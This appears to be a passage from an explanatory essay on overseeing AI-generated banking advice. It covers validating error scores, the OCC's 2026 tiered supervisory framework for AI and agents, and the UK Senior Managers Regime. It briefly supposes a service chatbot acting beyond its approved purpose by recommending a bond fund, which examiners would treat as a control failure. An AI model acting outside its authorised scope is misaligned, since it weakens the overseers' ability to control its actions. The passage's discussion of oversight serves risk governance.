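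All three could decide which answers a customer receives unchecked, and an error by any of them would hurt the customer equally. The regulators left generative AI out because it is new and changing quickly, and told banks to choose controls for it through their own risk management. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in its notice *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it plans to ask for information on how banks use generative AI.

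A bank could still apply the principles to any score, starting with the score's purpose, because the Federal Reserve warns that even a sound model is risky when misused. A score built to find complaints may be useless for finding bad advice. A score would generally count as higher risk if it helps the bank comply with regulations or covers every answer the bank sends.

The people who test the score should be able to make the bank change it. If they find that it misses advice about early withdrawals from pensions, they need the power to lower the threshold, even though customers will then wait longer. They should also look for weaknesses that the score shares with the model that writes the answers, which the guidance calls aggregate risk. If neither has access to the client's plan to buy a flat, the model can present the bond fund as suitable and the score can fail to flag the answer for review.

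The next step is to compare the scores with outcomes. Suppose a bank releases answers with an average error probability of 0.5%, according to their scores. Experts check a random sample of 600, expecting about three errors, and find nine. If the 0.5% figure were right, fewer than one in 200 such samples would contain nine or more errors. The bank should recalibrate the score, and could meanwhile hold every answer on the subjects where the errors occurred.

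Banks can compare a credit model's predictions with actual defaults, but the outcome data for advice will always be less complete. A client may take ten years to find out that her pension was in the wrong fund, and even then a falling market could have caused her losses.

A bank that buys the score from a vendor still has a duty to test it. Even if the vendor keeps its code and training data secret, the bank can test the score on its own past answers.

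### Examiners and "super intelligence"

On 4 November 2026, the OCC filled part of the gap for generative AI with a framework for its bank examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a term the US government now uses for AI in general. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it, and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less, because a simple program that can start payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

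The framework has four illustrative tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 4 as covering systems under human control that expose no customer or financial data, and Tier 1 as covering those with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the framework requires no scoring formula and sets no fixed controls for each tier. Examiners may also consider whether the bank can reverse an action, a factor few sensitivity scores include. For example, a bank can refund a mistaken fee but can't easily undo a client's sale of shares at the bottom of the market.

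The tiers take account of human oversight, so they share a weakness with Utah's grades for legal services. A bank could place its answering system in a safer tier because employees approve every reply, then use that tier to justify giving those employees less time. A separate test therefore has to establish whether the oversight is real. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that one question under the framework, for uses with serious consequences, is whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Under the framework, a single validation may also not be enough when a vendor's update or a new instruction can change how a system behaves.

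The framework encourages banks to set testable limits. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a bank may specify which actions a system can take alone and which call for review, approval, abstention or escalation. If the system goes beyond its approved purpose, examiners may treat that as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable, as when a service chatbot recommends a bond fund that suits the client. The framework also suggests a fresh review before a tool for internal research starts serving customers, the point where the law firm's lease memo went wrong.

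None of this creates new duties, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, but examiners will have it to refer to. Even before it came out, regulators were asking banks whether humans remained involved in key AI decisions, according to the Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

The OCC disclosed in a footnote that it prepared the framework with the help of AI, and that "a human" reviewed, edited and approved it. A broker sending a retail communication would have to record who approved it and on what date.

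### Britain's answer: one executive per process

A principal who approves a message is responsible for it. Someone else decides how many messages she sees in a day, which threshold the software uses and what her screen shows, and the United Kingdom's Senior Managers Regime assigns responsibility to that person.

The regime began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. It followed a parliamentary inquiry that found top bankers had escaped blame for the 2008 crisis by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Regulators must approve each senior manager before she starts the role, and a written statement sets out her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, regulators can fine or ban her if they show that she didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. Parliament had first planned to make managers prove their innocence,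 but dropped the idea before the regime started.

Carlos Abarca's case is the closest to that of an executive who buys an AI system. He was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank that moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. The move locked many customers out of their accounts. A sister company ran the platform, and in 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, fined Abarca £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that this supplier was ready. Regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million.

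By the same reasoning, an executive in charge of a bank's AI answers couldn't rely on the vendor's word that its score identifies 95% of harmful answers. She would need to have the score tested on the bank's own answers, and to act if the reviewers reported that they couldn't keep up. This makes it harder to turn the reviewer into the scapegoat Elish describes, because the executive, who controls the reviewer's workload, also has something to lose.

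The evidence that the regime has improved conduct is limited. In a PRA evaluation published in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this. A 2019 review by the Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator, found that senior managers at banks were clear about what they were accountable for, but that firms often couldn't explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

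Regulators have fined very few people under the regime, but the number of fines can't show whether managers now take more care or cases are too hard to prove. There is also no good comparison group, because every British bank joined on the same day, at a time when other reforms had also changed how banks paid and supervised their staff. The burden on firms is easier to see, since they must prepare and update statements for each manager and wait for approvals. In July 2025 the government proposed changes that it said would halve this burden.
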